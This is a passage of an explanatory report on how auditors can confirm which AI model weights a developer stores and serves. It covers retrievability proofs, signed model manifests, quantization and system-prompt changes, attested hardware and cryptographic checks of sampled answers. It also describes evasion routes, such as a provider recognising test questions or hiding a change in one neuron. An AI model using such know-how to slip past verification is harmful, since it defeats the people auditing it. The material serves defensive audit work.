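Asking the developer to repeat the registered digest would prove nothing, because it could keep the digest and delete the file. Juels and Kaliski (2013), in *PORs*, describe a better test called a proof of retrievability, which convinces a verifier that it could get the whole file back. The simplest version uses a keyed hash, whose output depends on a secret key as well as on the file:

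1. While the verifier has access to the file, it picks several secret keys and computes a digest with each.
2. The verifier keeps the keys and digests, and the archive keeps the file.
3. To make a check, the verifier reveals one key and asks for the matching digest.
4. The archive needs the file to compute the answer, because it did not know the key in advance.

Each key works only once, and the archive has to read the whole file every time. Juels and Kaliski consider this too burdensome for an archive of large files. The burden matters less for an annual audit, since hashing even a large checkpoint takes only minutes.

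In their main scheme, the archive reads only a small part of the file for each check. The verifier first adds an error-correcting code, redundant data that can restore missing parts. It then encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks. At each check, the verifier names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. The archive cannot tell sentinels from other blocks, so if it has deleted a fifth of the file, it has probably lost about a fifth of the sentinels. A check of 100 sentinels would miss that loss about once in five billion checks. It would probably miss damage to only three bits, but the error-correcting code could repair that damage. These additions make the file about 15% larger.

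The sentinel scheme suits a customer who hands a file to a backup service. It fits an AI developer poorly, because the auditor would have to encrypt the archive with a key that the developer does not hold. The auditor could instead use a Merkle tree of the registered file and ask for random chunks. Suppose the developer has split a 100-gigabyte checkpoint into 100,000 chunks and lost 1% of them. Asking for 460 chunks would reveal the loss with 99% probability, but it would also show the auditor about half a percent of the model.

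None of these methods would expose the file of zeros, so somebody has to examine the file at registration. The proposal's author suggests that auditors who already have access for safety evaluations could certify it. The best time is before the model is retired, because the auditor can still run the file and compare its answers with those of the public service. After retirement, the auditor can compare them only with old records of the model's answers.

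### Signed model files

Some companies already publish digests of model files as part of a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher hashes every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the file names and digests, called a manifest. The manifest can include the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

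Maruseac and colleagues give SHA-256 as the example hash function. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says the signing software also supports BLAKE2. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the publisher of a very large model can hash portions of a file separately. A user recomputes the digests and accepts the model only if they all match. Users who need only some of the files can check those alone.

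An auditor also has to know which files the manifest leaves out. The software skips Git's version-control files by default, and a publisher can tell it to skip others. Checking the signature won't detect changes to skipped files.

The publisher can sign with its own key or certificate, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to the signer's online identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in an append-only log, where a company can spot signatures that a rogue employee made in its name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) guarantees a log entry only for signatures made through Sigstore, so an auditor who wants a public record needs to know which method the publisher used.

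NVIDIA is the largest confirmed user. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and customers check them against NVIDIA's certificate. IBM signs its Granite models through its own identity service. Its *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking them but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, built by Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle, that automatically signs models at upload under the uploader's identity.

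All three cases involve files that customers can download and hash. The signature protects those customers if anyone other than the signer alters the model after signing, but an auditor must also suspect the signer, so the auditor needs collision resistance. The signer can also sign a poor or dishonest model. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

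Sigstore's software accepts only elliptic-curve keys when a publisher keeps its key on a security device. AI companies reportedly found a weakness in this type of key in December 2026, so an auditor should keep its own copy of the digests, as with any signed register.

### Compression, fine-tuning and system prompts

An honest provider often serves a file that differs from the registered one. The most common reason is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 100-gigabyte checkpoint to about 25 gigabytes. The compressed model may answer almost identically, but its digest looks unrelated to the original's. CoSAI says producers must create a new signature after quantization, fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or any other change to the model.

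The opposite problem, where the digest matches but the model behaves differently, is more dangerous. A developer can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on without changing the main weights. It can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before each user's message. The table shows how such changes affect a digest that covers only the main weight files.

| Change | Digest of the main weights | Behaviour |
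|---|---|---|
| Saving the same weights in another file format | different | same |
| Quantization | different | usually similar |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | different | different |
| Fine-tuning with an add-on | same | different |
| New system prompt | same | can differ greatly |
| New safety filter or sampling settings | same | can differ greatly |

The developer can solve part of this problem by registering a manifest of everything that affects an answer, including add-ons, prompts, filters and settings. It would have to register a new one whenever any of these changed, which could be every few days. The auditor could then see which part had changed and decide whether the old test results still applied.

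For a quantized copy, the developer can register the digests of both the original and the copy and name the conversion program. If the program rounds each weight by a fixed rule, the auditor can repeat the conversion and should get exactly the same file. Some programs choose the rounding by running the model on sample text, so differences between chips can change the resulting file, as they can when training is re-run. The auditor would then have to test the quantized copy separately.

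### Hashing on site and attested hardware

The most direct way to tie a digest to a served model is to visit the data centre and hash the file on the servers. Hashing takes minutes per server, and the auditor can check a sample instead of every server. If one server in ten ran a different model, checking 30 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The provider must not know in advance when the visit will happen or which servers will be chosen, or it could load the right file just before the check.

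A file on a server's disk may also differ from the weights loaded into its chips' memory. CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it, which makes a mismatch less likely but does not rule it out. To check the memory by hashing it, the auditor would need to know how the server splits and arranges the weights, and calculate the expected digest of each piece from the registered file. Even then, the result would hold only for the moment of the check.

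Attested hardware can repeat the check without a visit. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype, AICert, around the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. As the server starts, the chip records digests of the server's basic software, so any alteration changes the record. AICert then links the training code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. The same method can cover a model in use if the software recorded by the chip hashes the weights as it loads them.

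Hashing a large model at startup adds a few minutes but does not slow individual answers. Aguirre and Millet do not report how much their complete system slows a computer. Their prototype handled only fine-tuning, required publicly available data and ran on Microsoft's cloud. No outside party had audited it, and its robustness was untested. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that a provider with physical access has not tampered with the hardware. The measured software must block add-ons that the provider loads later, or the attested digest will cover only part of the model.

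### Checking sampled answers

An auditor can also test whether a particular answer came from the committed weights. Asking the provider test questions is not enough by itself, because a provider that recognised them could use the registered model only for the auditor. In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the provider instead issues a receipt for every answer before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The software company LambdaClass developed the protocol with researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems. It works as follows:

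1. The verifier downloads the model's public weights, computes a Merkle root over them and prepares some secret random numbers.
2. The provider answers questions as usual. With each answer, it returns a short receipt that commits it to the prompt, the settings and the intermediate results.
3. The verifier picks some tokens of some answers, and the provider reveals the intermediate results behind them.
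4. The verifier checks these against the receipt and the weights on an ordinary processor.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of numbers x. If the provider claims that the result is y, the verifier could repeat the multiplication, but a faster test exists. Before the audit, it picks a secret list of random numbers r and calculates v = rᵀW. It then checks whether

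v · x = r · y.

If y is correct, both sides equal rᵀWx. If y is off by e, the two sides agree only when r · e = 0, which is very unlikely if the provider does not know r. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the test takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million.

LambdaClass reports that recording the intermediate results slows answer generation by 12% to 14%. Creating the receipts takes additional time, which LambdaClass measures separately. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a routine check takes 1.3 milliseconds per token and a full check of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a verifier could fully check 3,200 tokens in about half a minute. Storage is the larger burden, because the provider has to keep the intermediate results until the challenge period ends.

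Attention, one part of the model, gives slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier accepts small deviations there. LambdaClass measured the corrected version of this check on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More than 99.8% of the values were within one step on an 8-bit scale, but the largest deviations were 8 and 9 steps. A routine check also examines only a sample of the data stored from earlier in the conversation.

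CommitLLM requires public weights, which rules out most leading commercial models unless the developer gives the auditor private access. The tests used 8-bit versions of the models, so a provider using those versions would have to commit to the compressed weights and not just the original release. The receipt covers the prompt and settings as well as the weights, so an audit can expose some changes that a digest of the weights would miss.

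Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a protocol whose verifier needs only a Merkle root of the weights. The provider computes an answer and commits to the activations, the values that the model's artificial neurons produced along the way. The verifier then picks a random path backward through the network, with one neuron in each layer. For each neuron j on the path, the provider reveals its activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The verifier checks that

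aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where φ is a fixed function that the model applies to the sum.

On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof, which was about 3.4 megabytes, took 12.4 milliseconds. A full zero-knowledge proof of the same computation with zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, though it was only 183 kilobytes. The faster method reveals some of the model's weights with every proof, so a developer with secret weights might allow only a trusted auditor to use it.

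The method's speed comes with a weaker guarantee. In the experiments, substituting a model with clearly different behaviour left discrepancies on every path tested. Attempts to forge matching activations also failed, including in about 3.5 million path checks on Llama 2. But Anchuri and colleagues point out that a provider could concentrate its changes in one neuron of a layer. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has at most one chance in 4,096 of finding the change, and the verifier would need about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance. They also warn that attackers might exploit rounding errors in quantized models. The method is therefore better at detecting a cheaper substitute model than a small, deliberate change to an answer.

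The protocol assumes somebody correctly computed the commitment to the weights at the end of training. If the developer committed to the wrong model, every answer from that model would pass, so the auditor still needs evidence of where the file came from. The digests in the weight tree also have to be full length, as in any Merkle tree that a developer builds.

Other schemes use compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Di Ferrante, 2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output, and checking an answer takes less time than generating it. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the features active inside the model. This adds 18.5% to the work for a single request but at most 2.1% in batches of 32. Both schemes rely on statistical differences between models, not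 on digest length.

An auditor can also tie a test score to a registered model without seeing the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals its test questions, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produce the claimed score. Committing first prevents the developer from choosing a model to suit the questions, but the proof does not show that customers receive the same model.

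### What audits and laws ask for

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Higher levels give the auditor more access and rely less on the company's statements. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Evidence about which model is in use |
|---|---|---|
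| 1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | mainly the company's own statements |
| 2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | statistical signatures that compare the audited and deployed models |
| 3, high | several years; several million dollars a year | full access to the models, continuous monitoring and cryptographic records of training |
| 4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and inspection of weights and deployment settings |

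Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if large investments began soon. Even level 4 would not protect against an unknown weakness in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm.

The description of the levels does not list a digest of the weights as a requirement. The cryptographic records at levels 3 and 4 would probably include digests, but auditors could ask for them much earlier. At level 1, a developer could register digests of the model and settings behind the test service with almost no extra work. The auditor could not yet confirm that the digests came from that model and those settings, but a later audit with more access could check the developer's files against them.

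It is unclear whether the law requires a developer to provide a weight digest. Aguirre and Millet wrote in 2024 that the EU AI Act requires detailed documentation but leaves regulators to trust the provider's account of how it trained a model. Article 12, the Act's logging rule, covers events, not weights. A requirement could still exist elsewhere in the Act, in another country's law or in a technical standard. An auditor who needs a digest should therefore write it into the audit agreement rather than assume the law already requires it.
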